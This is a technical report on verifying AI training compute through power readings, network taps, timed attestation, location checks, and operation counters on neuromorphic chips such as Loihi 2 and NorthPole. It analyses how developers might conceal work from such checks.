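A verifier can't calculate the number of operations from a chip's energy use alone, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the distance the data travels, the voltage and the values being multiplied. The operator controls all of these. Suppose a developer declares 100 operations, and each could legitimately use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 120 units. If the declared work actually uses 80, the developer has 40 units left, enough for 80 hidden operations at 0.5 units each. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

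Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on A100s and assumed a perfect meter. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the same period in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. The 116% is an upper limit that real hardware might not reach, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%.

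Over 30 days, 100,000 A100s could perform about 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations at each chip's 16-bit rate of 312 trillion per second. If 41% of that were hidden, the hidden work could reach 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much as the whole training run of Llama 3.1 405B. With the strongest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including re-running the declared work at a known voltage and clock speed, the share that could be hidden fell to 5.9%, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check, but it works much better when combined with re-running the work.

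### Power draw without a clock

In a clocked chip, the wires that distribute the clock signal switch on every tick, even when the circuits they reach are idle. Designers can reduce this waste by turning the clock off in idle parts of the chip. An asynchronous circuit has no clock, so it switches mainly when data arrives. Its power trace should show bursts that follow the work, without a clock's regular pulse, and should fall closer to the static level when the chip is idle.

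The lack of a clock pulse in an asynchronous chip would make little difference to the classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, while an H100's clock runs about 90,000 times faster. The patterns the classifiers detect come from phases of the program, such as the optimizer update, and an asynchronous accelerator running the same program would probably have similar phases. The once-a-second rhythm at the facility meter comes from thousands of chips waiting for one another. It would persist with clockless chips, but might weaken if ordinary GPUs trained in groups that seldom synchronised.

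Estimating the number of operations from power use could be harder on an asynchronous chip. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so a chip at 0.7 volts uses about half as much energy per operation as one at 1 volt. On a GPU, voltage and clock speed usually change together, so a verifier who can measure the clock speed learns something about the voltage. An asynchronous chip has no clock and slows down when the voltage falls, so the verifier would have to measure the voltage directly.

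### What the smart-card experiments measured

Most experiments on the power draw of asynchronous circuits aimed instead to stop outsiders from learning anything from it. An attacker can try to find a smart card's secret key by recording the card's power draw over thousands of encryptions and looking for tiny differences that depend on the key. A steady clock makes it easier to line up the recordings.

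In *Improving Smart Card Security Using Self-Timed Circuits* (2002), Moore, Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed removing the clock and sending each bit over two wires. A signal on the first wire means 0, a signal on the second means 1, and both wires return to rest before the next bit. On a single ordinary wire, the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 needs no switching after the first bit, while 1, 0, 1, 0 needs a switch every time. With two wires, each sequence causes four signals, so an ideal circuit would draw the same power whatever the data. Real pairs of wires never match perfectly, so some differences in power remain.

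The team built a test chip, which Fournier, Moore and colleagues attacked (*Security Evaluation of Asynchronous Circuits*, 2003). They concluded that asynchronous circuits can resist tampering better than clocked ones, but they also found weaknesses, some of which they thought were inherent in clockless design.

These experiments tested whether small differences in a chip's power draw revealed which values it was processing. They don't show that an asynchronous chip can hide its total energy use, which a meter on the supply cable would still record. The two-wire method might even make operations easier to count. Kimpson and colleagues list the values being multiplied as one reason energy per operation is uncertain, and a balanced circuit would reduce that uncertainty. An asynchronous circuit with one wire per bit, such as a simple micropipeline, would not have this benefit because it lacks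 the balanced wiring.

### Network taps and sampled recomputation

The network offers more detailed evidence than power, because the data that enters and leaves a group of chips can identify the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a system for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. It would work roughly as follows:

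1. Guards and inspectors make sure that a group of AI servers can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. Passive optical splitters copy the traffic to a network tap, a simple device that computes hashes of everything it receives.
2. The hashes go to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and a list of what each part represents.
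3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three computers from separate supply chains, trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party respectively, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and normally it contains little more than the hashes that passed.

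As in Shavit's scheme, the operator commits to its records by hashing them before the verifier chooses which to check. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the violations are, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If an operator falsified 1% of the records, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing it. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks.

Cankaya argues that verifiers can learn too little about a model's purpose from a FLOP total, and wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model. A verifier who has confirmed the model and the number of tokens could also calculate the total.

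The table shows how much of the system would have to change for a different kind of accelerator.

| Part of the system | Effect of changing the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters, taps and hashes | None, as long as all outside traffic uses the monitored cables |
| Random choice of records | None |
| Boundary around the chips | May need to move if the chips exchange data differently |
| Recomputation | Needs the same type of chip or an exact emulator for it |
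| Memory challenges | Need new measurements of capacity and response time |

Recomputation depends on the chip because of the same rounding differences that complicate replay. Cankaya proposes that operators record the chip type, software, batch sizes and how work is divided between chips, so that an emulator can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. For a spiking chip, operators might also need to record the order in which events arrived.

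The boundary is a bigger problem for training than for inference. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve users while sending little more than text and control messages outside the group. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange much more data, so the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal links.

Like FlexHEG's interlock, a tap cannot record work that stays inside the boundary, so Cankaya wants nearly all outgoing traffic to be reproducible from what went in. Another safeguard would compare the declared work with the machines' memory and computing capacity to see how much capacity the declared work leaves unexplained. Hidden signals, such as radio emissions or changes in power draw, could bypass the cables. Cankaya aims to limit these to less than a few kilobits per second because blocking them completely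 would be much harder.

The parts are mostly ordinary network equipment, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya lists unsolved engineering problems, including the secure installation of the taps, the power filters and the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

### Memory challenges

A machine's response time can also help a verifier check what is in its memory. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for a randomly chosen piece of data that the operator claims to have in a particular memory. A correct answer that arrives quickly enough suggests that the data was there.

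The same method can show that a machine has no spare memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers, which the operator cannot compress, and then asks for samples of them. If the numbers take up all the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours.

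Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching the data from another server adds 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. With carefully tuned equipment, the network delay varies randomly by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But according to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

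An asynchronous memory controller would probably not ruin this test. If its speed varied by 20%, a 200-nanosecond response would change by only 40 nanoseconds, far less than the delay added by fetching the data from elsewhere.

### Timed attestation

SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2023, uses response time to check what code a GPU is running, without relying on a secret key in the chip. The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU uses it to calculate a checksum, a short value that depends on the contents of its memory, including the checking program itself. The program keeps all the GPU's processor blocks and registers busy, so if an attacker has altered the memory, the extra instructions needed to produce the right checksum take extra time. The verifier accepts only a correct checksum that arrives before a deadline.

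The deadline has to be close to the fastest possible time for an honest answer. If an attacker finds a faster way to calculate the checksum, they could use the time saved to run the extra instructions and still meet the deadline. The timing must also be precise. As Cankaya describes it, SAGE times the response with a protected program on the same computer as the GPU, which avoids the much larger variations in delay over a long network connection.

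Suppose an honest answer takes 100 milliseconds on average and cheating adds 5%. If honest times vary by up to 1%, the verifier can set the deadline at 101 milliseconds and reject a cheating answer that takes 105. If they vary by up to 10%, the verifier has to set the deadline at 110 milliseconds to avoid rejecting honest answers, and will then accept the cheating answer too.

A chip's clock helps a verifier judge response times because it fixes how long each step takes, but the verifier has to know the clock's speed. An H100 running at 1.98 GHz is about 8% faster than one at 1.83 GHz, so a verifier who assumed the lower speed would miss a cheat that added 5% extra work. The verifier should therefore base the deadline for a response on the chip's highest clock speed. Groq's chips would suit this method better than ordinary GPUs because they run on fixed schedules.

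Timing-based attestation would work less well on an asynchronous chip, because the chip's speed is not fixed. Repeating the test would average out random variation, but the owner could cool the chip or raise its voltage to make it run faster, leaving time for the extra instructions needed to cheat. The verifier would have to measure temperature and voltage during the test, or use another form of attestation.

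### Checking location by signal delay

Response time can also limit how far away a chip is. US legislators have proposed requiring location checks for exported AI chips, and one method is to have trusted servers send each chip a random number and time its signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

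distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A one-millisecond uncertainty in the round-trip time therefore means a 100-kilometre uncertainty in the distance. A cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres, because a radio link can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip, or at least its signing key, is nearby. A slow reply could come from distance, a busy network or a deliberate delay, so it proves very little. If an indirect cable route and busy equipment add 5 milliseconds, the radius of the area where the chip could be grows by 500 kilometres.

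The chip's clock hardly affects this calculation. One tick at 1.83 GHz lasts 0.55 nanoseconds, or about 5.5 centimetres of distance. Even 10,000 unexpected ticks would add only 550 metres. If an asynchronous circuit took a millisecond to sign the reply and its speed varied by 20%, the error would be 20 kilometres. That would rarely matter to a verifier who only wants to know which country the chip is in.

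## Loihi 2: a neuromorphic chip without a global clock

Loihi 2 is a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021 to run spiking neural networks. It has no global clock, so a licence can't be measured in clock cycles, but the chip does count some of its work. It can also keep learning while in use, which makes it hard to say when training ends.

### How the chip works

Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes a chip with up to 128 neuron cores and six small microprocessors. The chip can hold up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, the connections between neurons. Each core stores the weights of its incoming connections in its own 192 kilobytes of memory, so a network that doesn't fit on one chip needs more chips.

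The cores communicate by spikes, which travel as short messages through a grid of routers. On the first Loihi, a spike carried no value, but on Loihi 2 it can carry an integer, which the receiving core multiplies by the weight of each connection. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) notes that the cores send only non-zero messages.

Davies (2018), who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, describes the first Loihi's circuits as "bundled data", a design that delays each request signal until the logic has had time to finish. Slides from Intel (2022) show that each small control circuit has a local clock that serves only the logic attached to it. In *Loihi Architecture overview*, Davies (2019) explains that a core's workload varies and often stalls unpredictably, which suits circuits that wait for data instead of a clock. The first Loihi's microprocessors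 were ordinary clocked ones.

The cores still need to agree on when one time step of the network ends and the next begins. They do this by barrier synchronisation, in which each core exchanges messages with its neighbours to signal that it has finished. According to WikiChip's *Loihi*, the cores first flush out any spikes still in transit, and then the time step advances. A step therefore lasts as long as its work requires. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (Frady, Orchard and colleagues, 2020) reports a measured barrier time of 16.2 microseconds across 768 first-generation chips. On a single Loihi 2, a whole step can take less than 0.2 microseconds.

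Szczerek and Podobas class the first Loihi as synchronous. That is a fair description of its time steps but not of its circuits.

### One spike, from sender to weight update

Suppose neuron A on one core connects to neuron B on another, with a weight of 128. The steps below follow Davies's account of the first Loihi, which has the same base architecture as Loihi 2.

1. In time step 1, A's core updates A's running value, finds that it is above the threshold, resets it and emits a spike.
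2. The core looks up which other cores have neurons connected to A and sends each one a message. Routers move the message horizontally, then vertically.
3. B's core finds A's connections in its own memory and adds 128 to the input waiting for B. This is one synaptic operation. If A has connections to 500 neurons on that core, the message causes 500 synaptic operations.
4. The cores exchange barrier messages. Once every spike has arrived, time step 2 begins.
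5. B's core adds the waiting input to B's value. B crosses its threshold and fires too.
6. Because A fired just before B, the learning circuit strengthens the connection.

For the last step, the chip keeps a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021), in *Brian2Loihi*, tested a typical rule:

weight change = ¼ × (A's trace, if B is firing) − ¼ × (B's trace, if A is firing)

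With their settings, A's spike raises its trace to 120, and the trace loses an eighth of its value each step. The trace has fallen to 105 when B fires, so the weight rises by about 26, from 128 to 154. If B had fired just before A, the weight would have fallen by the same amount.

This rule uses only information from the two ends of the connection, whereas backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass in ordinary training, sends errors back through the whole network. Loihi 2's learning rules can include a third term, such as an error signal for a particular neuron, and Intel says this supports approximations of backpropagation.

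### Results can repeat even when timing varies

Spikes may reach B's core in a different order each time the network runs. This doesn't change B's total, because the weights are integers, and integers have the same sum in any order (as long as the total stays within range). The barrier also stops the core from updating B before all its input has arrived. Variations in circuit speed therefore affect when a time step ends, but not its result.

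Michaelis and colleagues tested this by writing a program that imitates the first Loihi on an ordinary computer. They ran a 500-neuron network on both the program and the chip. The network was chaotic, so one wrong spike would soon have led to others. Every spike matched for 100,000 time steps.

That network did not learn. When learning is on, the chip rounds some values up or down at random, and Michaelis and colleagues couldn't reproduce this rounding exactly because they didn't know the details of the chip's random number generator. The chip repeats the same rounding when it runs the same configuration again, so a verifier with a second chip could probably replay a training run exactly. A verifier with only a conventional computer would need Intel to disclose how the generator works.

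Loihi 2 should behave similarly, but the test covered only the first generation. Loihi 2's timing does vary a little. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026) found in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* that the average length of a time step differed by up to 2% across three trials of the same work.

Live input would complicate a replay. If a camera sends data to the chip, the time step in which a spike arrives depends on how fast the chip is running, so the prover would have to log the time step of every outside input as well as its content.

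The lack of a global clock need not prevent exact replay. Loihi uses integer arithmetic and a synchronization barrier, which together avoid the rounding differences that make replay difficult on GPUs.

### A cycle meter on Loihi 2

A meter for Petrie's licence would have to count something that ticks, and Loihi 2 has only two options, both poor. One is a microprocessor's clock, which can tick while the neuron cores are idle and doesn't set their speed. If the owner could slow that clock, the licence would last longer while the neuron cores kept working at full speed.

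The other option is to meter the local clocks in the neuron cores. Each clock drives a small piece of logic and pulses only when that logic is in use. A meter on one clock would miss work elsewhere, and adding up the pulses from all of them would count events rather than measure time. The check that compares two clocks would also fail, because local clocks have no fixed ratio to one another.

Stopping the chip might be easier than metering it. Frady and colleagues describe the barrier handshakes as blocking, so cores wait for them before continuing. A circuit that withheld these messages when a licence ran out should therefore freeze the whole network at the end of a time step, even across many chips. This would suit an off-switch that counts operations using a circuit in every core, like Petrie's security blocks.

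By contrast, SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic chip designed by Technische Universität Dresden and the University of Manchester, has about 150 small ARM processor cores, which have clocks but communicate asynchronously. A cycle meter could work on each core, but the regulator would have to add up the readings, and the cores can run at different speeds. The total would have the same weakness as on a GPU. Replay could also be harder than on Loihi if the software lets each core start its next time step without waiting for a barrier, because a late spike might then arrive in the wrong step.

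### Other meters for Loihi 2

Timcheck and colleagues describe several measurements that Loihi 2 already provides. Each core counts synaptic operations, neuron updates and reads from synaptic memory, and programmers can read these counts after a run. The chip also has probes for running time and tools for measuring power. The table compares these with other quantities that a meter might use.

| Meter | Does Loihi 2 report it? | How it can mislead |
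|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | Yes, for each core | Misses arithmetic in neuron programs and on the microprocessors |
| Neuron updates | Yes, for each core | One update may run a short program or a longer one |
| Spikes | No documented total for the chip | One spike can cause one synaptic operation or thousands |
| Messages | No simple counter; software estimates the traffic | The number depends on how the network is spread over the cores |
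| Time steps | The control software sets the number; a protected counter would be new | A step may contain no spikes or millions |
| Energy | Yes, through power profiling | Energy per operation varies with voltage and distance |
| Elapsed time | Yes, through runtime probes; a separate trusted oscillator would be new | Idle and busy time look the same |

Synaptic operations are the best of these for measuring training compute, but counting them can miss some of the arithmetic. Loihi 2 lets programmers write their own neuron models as short programs, with instructions to add, multiply and jump. A developer could move some arithmetic from the connections into these programs, and the chip would record only one neuron update each time a program ran, however many instructions it contained.

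Counting messages is harder than it sounds. Timcheck and colleagues wrote a tool that calculates the traffic on each link from how the programmer has arranged the network. The tool assumes that every neuron fires in every time step, so for a program that solves optimisation problems, where neurons often do not fire, they had to multiply the result by the measured activity. A verifier would want counters in the routers instead of this kind of estimate.

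Time steps are easy to count, but their number is a very poor measure of how much work a chip has done. At 0.2 microseconds per step, a licence for 10¹² steps would last 2.3 days. Intel's figures for its largest Loihi 2 system imply about 330 billion synaptic operations per second for each chip. At that rate, if all 120 million of a chip's synapses were active in every step, each step would take about 0.36 milliseconds and the same licence would last more than 11 years.

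A verifier with an energy meter would also need to know the voltage. WikiChip gives the first Loihi's supply voltage as 0.50 to 1.25 volts, and the same operation could take about six times as much energy at the top of that range as at the bottom.

The closest replacement for a cycle meter is a separate oscillator, a sealed crystal beside the chip that could measure elapsed time. The verifier could multiply that time by the chip's highest possible rate to get an upper limit on its work. To calculate that rate, the verifier would have to assume the highest voltage and best cooling the owner could manage.

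A monitor can't determine the amount of work from elapsed time, partly because the time also depends on how the network is arranged on the chip. Timcheck and colleagues calculated how much traffic the busiest link carries when every sending core communicates with every receiving core. In a hypothetical chip with 64 pairs of cores packed into a square, that link carries 128 units of traffic. If the pairs form an X across a larger grid, the busiest link carries 64 units. When traffic is the bottleneck, the square takes about twice as long to do the same synaptic operations.

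### Checking the counters against the time taken

Loihi 2's counters, like those on GPUs, are tools for programmers and may not withstand tampering. *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) explains that the chip's microprocessors can interact directly with registers in the neuron cores. An owner who controls the microprocessors' software might therefore be able to change a count.

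The time that a step takes could provide a check. Timcheck and colleagues estimate it as the largest of five quantities:

- neuron updates × time per update
- synaptic operations × time per operation
- memory reads × time per read
- data on the busiest link ÷ the link's bandwidth
- the minimum barrier time

For each core operation, the formula uses the count from the busiest core. It takes the largest quantity, not the sum, because the different kinds of work overlap. Predicted and measured times had a correlation of at least 0.97 in every set of tests. If a step took twice as long as the formula predicted from the reported counts, a verifier would have reason to investigate.

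But the overlap could also let a developer hide work. Suppose traffic makes a step last 100 microseconds, while the synaptic operations need only 40. A developer could more than double the synaptic operations without lengthening the step, then alter the counter to conceal the increase. The timing check would not detect the extra work, though a power reading might.

### Why synaptic operations have no fixed rate in FLOP

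A layer in which 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others has a million connections. A GPU that treats the layer as an ordinary matrix does a multiplication and an addition for every connection, or 2 million FLOP, even when the inputs are zero. Loihi 2 does a synaptic operation only when a spike arrives. The table shows one time step at two levels of activity. It counts two arithmetic operations for each synaptic operation and ten for each neuron update, which is Szczerek and Podobas's estimate for a common simple neuron model.

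| | 1% of neurons fire | 10% of neurons fire |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 10 | 100 |
| Synaptic operations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Neuron updates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic operations done | 30,000 | 210,000 |
| Arithmetic per synaptic operation | 3 | 2.1 |
| FLOP for the same layer as a full matrix | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Full-matrix FLOP per synaptic operation | 200 | 20 |

Both columns use the same network and number of time steps, but the network does ten times as many synaptic operations at 10% activity as at 1%. If a verifier counted each operation as 200 FLOP, their estimate of the FLOP for the full matrix would be correct at 1% activity and ten times too high at 10%.

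Counting only the arithmetic the chip performs gives a steadier rate, but it still varies. With the most detailed neuron model, which takes about 1,200 FLOP per update, the rate is 122 operations per synaptic operation at 1% activity and 14 at 10%. The rate also depends on the type of spike, because a spike that carries no value requires only an addition.

Loihi 2 also skips zero weights automatically, so removing 90% of the connections from this layer would cut the synaptic operations by another factor of ten. A rule for such chips would have to specify whether skipped operations count. If they do, the total won't reflect the computation saved by making a network sparse. If they don't, two developers could report very different totals for models of the same size.

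The simplest solution may be to report synaptic operations and neuron updates separately, together with the neuron model. A regulator could then apply any conversion and change it later without new measurements.

### When training and use happen together

A developer usually trains a conventional model, fixes its weights and then deploys it. A network on Loihi 2 can change its weights while in use, for example to adapt a robot arm's movements, so its training compute has no obvious end point.

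Counting only weight updates would leave out most of the computation that led to them, as it would for AlphaGo Zero. A spike from A to B may help move the robot's arm, and it also leaves a trace that later changes a weight. The three counters that Timcheck and colleagues use don't record weight updates, so on their own they would also miss part of the learning.

A safer approach is to count all operations on a network for as long as learning is on. That would overstate the amount of training done by a robot that learns only occasionally, but the developer could reduce the count by turning learning off. The total would keep growing after deployment, so a model could cross a legal threshold months after its release.

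Instead of relying on on-chip learning, developers can use Intel's software to train a network with backpropagation before loading it onto Loihi 2. This training can run on ordinary GPUs. The verifier should then look for the training run on the GPUs, because even a perfect meter on Loihi 2 would record only the model's later use. Researchers have run backpropagation entirely on the first Loihi, but only for a three-layer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

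### The weight-change ratio

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that current AI rules fit neuromorphic systems badly, and suggest tracking how much a deployed model is changing. Their measure is:

weight-change ratio = connections modified in a period ÷ all connections

If learning modifies 20,000 of a network's million connections during a period, the ratio is 2%. Kashif and colleagues would measure this with a one-bit flag that the chip raises whenever a learning rule updates a connection, and would sample the flags after a set number of uses. They say many neuromorphic chips can do this. Neither Intel's brief nor Timcheck and colleagues mention such a flag on Loihi 2, so the flag might need new circuits.

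A ratio near zero would suggest the model is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise could mean it is adapting to new data or that someone has tampered with it. The operator could publish the ratio without revealing the weights. A regulator could require limits on any model that changed too quickly.

The ratio would be a poor measure of training compute, however. Learning might change each of those 20,000 connections once or a thousand times, for a total of 20,000 or 20 million updates, and the ratio would be 2% either way. The ratio also doesn't show how large the changes were or what the model learned. Counting every update, including repeated ones, would be a better measure of the work.

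Slow learning could stay below any alarm threshold. A model that changed a different 0.1% of its weights in each period would change all of them in 1,000 periods. A verifier could detect this by comparing the current weights with an earlier copy.

The ratio might miss some changes. An owner could retrain the model on GPUs and load the new weights onto the chip. The ratio could stay at zero even though the model was completely different, because no learning rule on the chip made the change. A hash of the weights would reveal the replacement if learning was off and the weights were supposed to stay the same. The first Loihi could also adapt the thresholds at which its neurons fire. This changes a network's behaviour without changing any connection, so neither the ratio nor a hash of the weights would detect it.

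### How long a large training run would take

Hala Point is a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel (2024) says it has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, uses at most 2,600 watts, and can do up to 20 quadrillion operations per second. That is about the combined peak rate of ten H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in EU law, would take:

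10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years

The true time is probably much longer, because the advertised rate seems to include skipped work. Intel tested a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active at a time, so the chips would have done only about 1% of the full network's operations. Intel also gives a rate of 380 trillion synapses per second. At two operations per synapse, that is 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, about 1/26 of the advertised rate. Reaching 10²⁵ operations at that rate would take more than 400 years.

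Intel's test also measured how fast the system runs a network, not how fast it trains one. Memory would be another obstacle, because Llama 3.1 405B has more than three times as many parameters as Hala Point has synapses. Just holding the model's weights would take at least four such systems.

Hala Point was the largest neuromorphic system in the world when Intel announced it in April 2024. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion neurons. The number of neurons doesn't determine how fast a system does arithmetic, but even a system running at ten times Hala Point's advertised rate would need more than a year and a half to perform 10²⁵ operations.

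At the advertised rate, a developer could finish in 90 days by using about 64 Hala Points at once. At the rate Intel gives for synapses, it would take about 1,700, which would require nearly two million Loihi 2 chips. Intel describes Hala Point as a research prototype.

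## NorthPole and SpikingBrain: do brain-inspired systems escape operation counts?

Loihi 2 skips work when its neurons are silent, so its synaptic operations can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate. Kashif and colleagues, who proposed the weight-change ratio, conclude much more broadly that compute thresholds don't work for neuromorphic systems at all. Their main evidence is NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip from IBM that ran a language model on far less energy than a GPU. SpikingBrain, a pair of spiking language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, allows a second test of the claim because its developers published enough to estimate its training compute.

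### The case against FLOP thresholds

Regulators who set a FLOP threshold assume that more arithmetic brings more capability. If an event-driven chip did the same useful work as a GPU with a hundredth of the operations, a powerful system could stay far below the threshold, and regulators who looked only at FLOP would never examine it.

Kashif and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider a system's architecture. Under their proposal, makers of accelerators for edge devices, such as sensors and medical monitors, would have to publish energy per inference, the joules a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy need 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. Joules also make it easier to compare different kinds of chips. Neuromorphic researchers used to report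 results in units as different as synaptic operations per second and spikes per neuron. Under NeuroBench, a shared set of tests proposed in 2023, they report energy and speed alongside accuracy.

A weakness in the argument is that Kashif and colleagues describe FLOPs as operations per second, while the training thresholds they criticise are totals. A slow chip takes longer to reach 10²⁵ operations, and using less energy doesn't change the count. A chip can avoid the threshold only by achieving the same result with fewer operations.

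### What kind of chip NorthPole is

NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside the computing circuits. It resembles the brain mainly in this layout and is otherwise closer to a GPU than to Loihi 2.

NorthPole has a clock. The Next Platform reports that its speed can be set between 25 and 425 MHz, and contrasts the chip with TrueNorth, IBM's earlier neuromorphic design. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists hand-crafted clock trees, the wiring that carries the clock signal across the chip, among the design challenges. Modha (2024) measured a NorthPole board at 350 and 400 MHz.

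IBM's operation counts imply a similar speed. According to Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, each core performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 4-bit integers. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, rate a rack of 288 chips at 115 quadrillion of these operations per second. The clock speed behind that rating is:

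115 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (288 × 256 × 4,096) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸ ticks per second, or 380 MHz

Petrie's cycle licence would therefore work on NorthPole much as it does on a GPU. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles would last about a month at this speed and permit up to 1.05 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations. The same licence would permit about as many 8-bit operations on an H100.

NorthPole doesn't appear to use spikes either. The Next Platform concludes that, "as far as we can tell", its cores do ordinary vector and matrix arithmetic and don't emulate synapses. Appuswamy and colleagues describe a matrix multiplier in every core. In *PNAS*, Modha (2025) calls NorthPole an "AI Accelerator" and says the IBM team is driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

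The chip also isn't event-driven in the way Loihi 2 is. According to IBM's 2023 paper in *Science*, quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, NorthPole's programs have no branches that depend on the data. The chip follows the same sequence of instructions whatever values it receives, so it probably can't skip multiplications by zero. As with Groq's chips, a verifier who had the compiled program could count the operations before the chip ran it. The matrix arithmetic uses integers, which would also make an exact replay easier than on a GPU.

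According to the same IBM paper, NorthPole does not support training, and its low-precision arithmetic is only enough for inference. Kashif and colleagues cite the NorthPole benchmark when they write that neuromorphic systems learn continuously in use, but NorthPole can't do this because it runs weights trained elsewhere.

### The benchmark behind the 72.7-fold advantage

Appuswamy and colleagues ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. They put each of the model's 14 layers on a separate card and split the output layer between the other two. The cards generated 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts, or 42 tokens per second per watt. An H100 generated 0.58 tokens per second per watt, so NorthPole was about 72.7 times as energy-efficient.

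However, the H100 was serving one user at a time and NorthPole was serving 28. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which is about 1.5 gigabytes for this model with 4-bit weights. If it serves 16 users together, it can read the weights once and use them for 16 tokens. NorthPole avoids most of this traffic by keeping all the weights on its chips. The table gives each card's results at different batch sizes (the number of users served together).

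| Chip and batch size | Tokens per second | Power assumed or measured | Joules per token | NorthPole's advantage in energy | Time between tokens for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 28 | 1,772 | 42 W | 0.024 | – | 1.0 ms |
| H100, 1 | 406 | 700 W | 1.72 | 72.7 times | 2.5 ms |
| H100, 16 | 3,347 | 700 W | 0.21 | 8.8 times | 4.8 ms |
| L4 (a low-power Nvidia GPU), 64 | 1,381 | 72 W | 0.052 | 2.2 times | 46 ms |

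NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage is over the H100 at its least efficient, with a batch size of 1. Raising the H100's batch size to 16 cuts the advantage to 8.8-fold. NorthPole is still faster for each user, which matters for applications that need an immediate answer, despite using an older manufacturing process than any of the GPUs.

Even the 8.8 may be too high. Appuswamy and colleagues couldn't measure how the GPUs' power draw changed with batch size, so they used one fixed power figure for each GPU and acknowledged that this might understate GPU efficiency. NorthPole and the GPUs both used 4-bit weights, but NorthPole also used 4 bits for the values passed between layers, while the GPUs used 16 because no suitable GPU software for 4-bit values was available. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's advantage mainly to its fast on-chip memory and only secondarily to the lower precision.

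The comparison also depends on what the power figures include. The 42 watts cover only the NorthPole card. DeBole and colleagues give 30 kilowatts for the whole rack of 288 cards, including its servers, or 104 watts per card. The H100 figure also leaves out its server, so a fair comparison would include server power for both chips. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the power of the full platform together with the batch size, text length and precision, because all of these affect efficiency figures.

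### The same model needs about the same operations

At the usual two operations per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs:

2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ operations per token

The number of operations per token is the same for NorthPole and the H100 because both ran the same model. Attention adds at most about 8% to this count for texts of the length used in the test. The energy per operation differs between the chips. Dividing the joules per token by 6 billion gives about 290 trillionths of a joule for the H100 at batch size 1, about 35 at batch size 16, and 4 for NorthPole.

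Kashif and colleagues instead suggest that NorthPole needed about a hundredth as many operations as the H100. They infer this from the density of "synaptic events", but a chip that multiplies matrices has no synaptic events. A hundredfold reduction would mean about 60 million operations per token, so only about 30 million of the model's 3 billion weights could be used for each token. Nothing in IBM's description of the test suggests this. The measured 72.7-fold difference is in energy, and a chip can use far less energy while doing the same multiplications.

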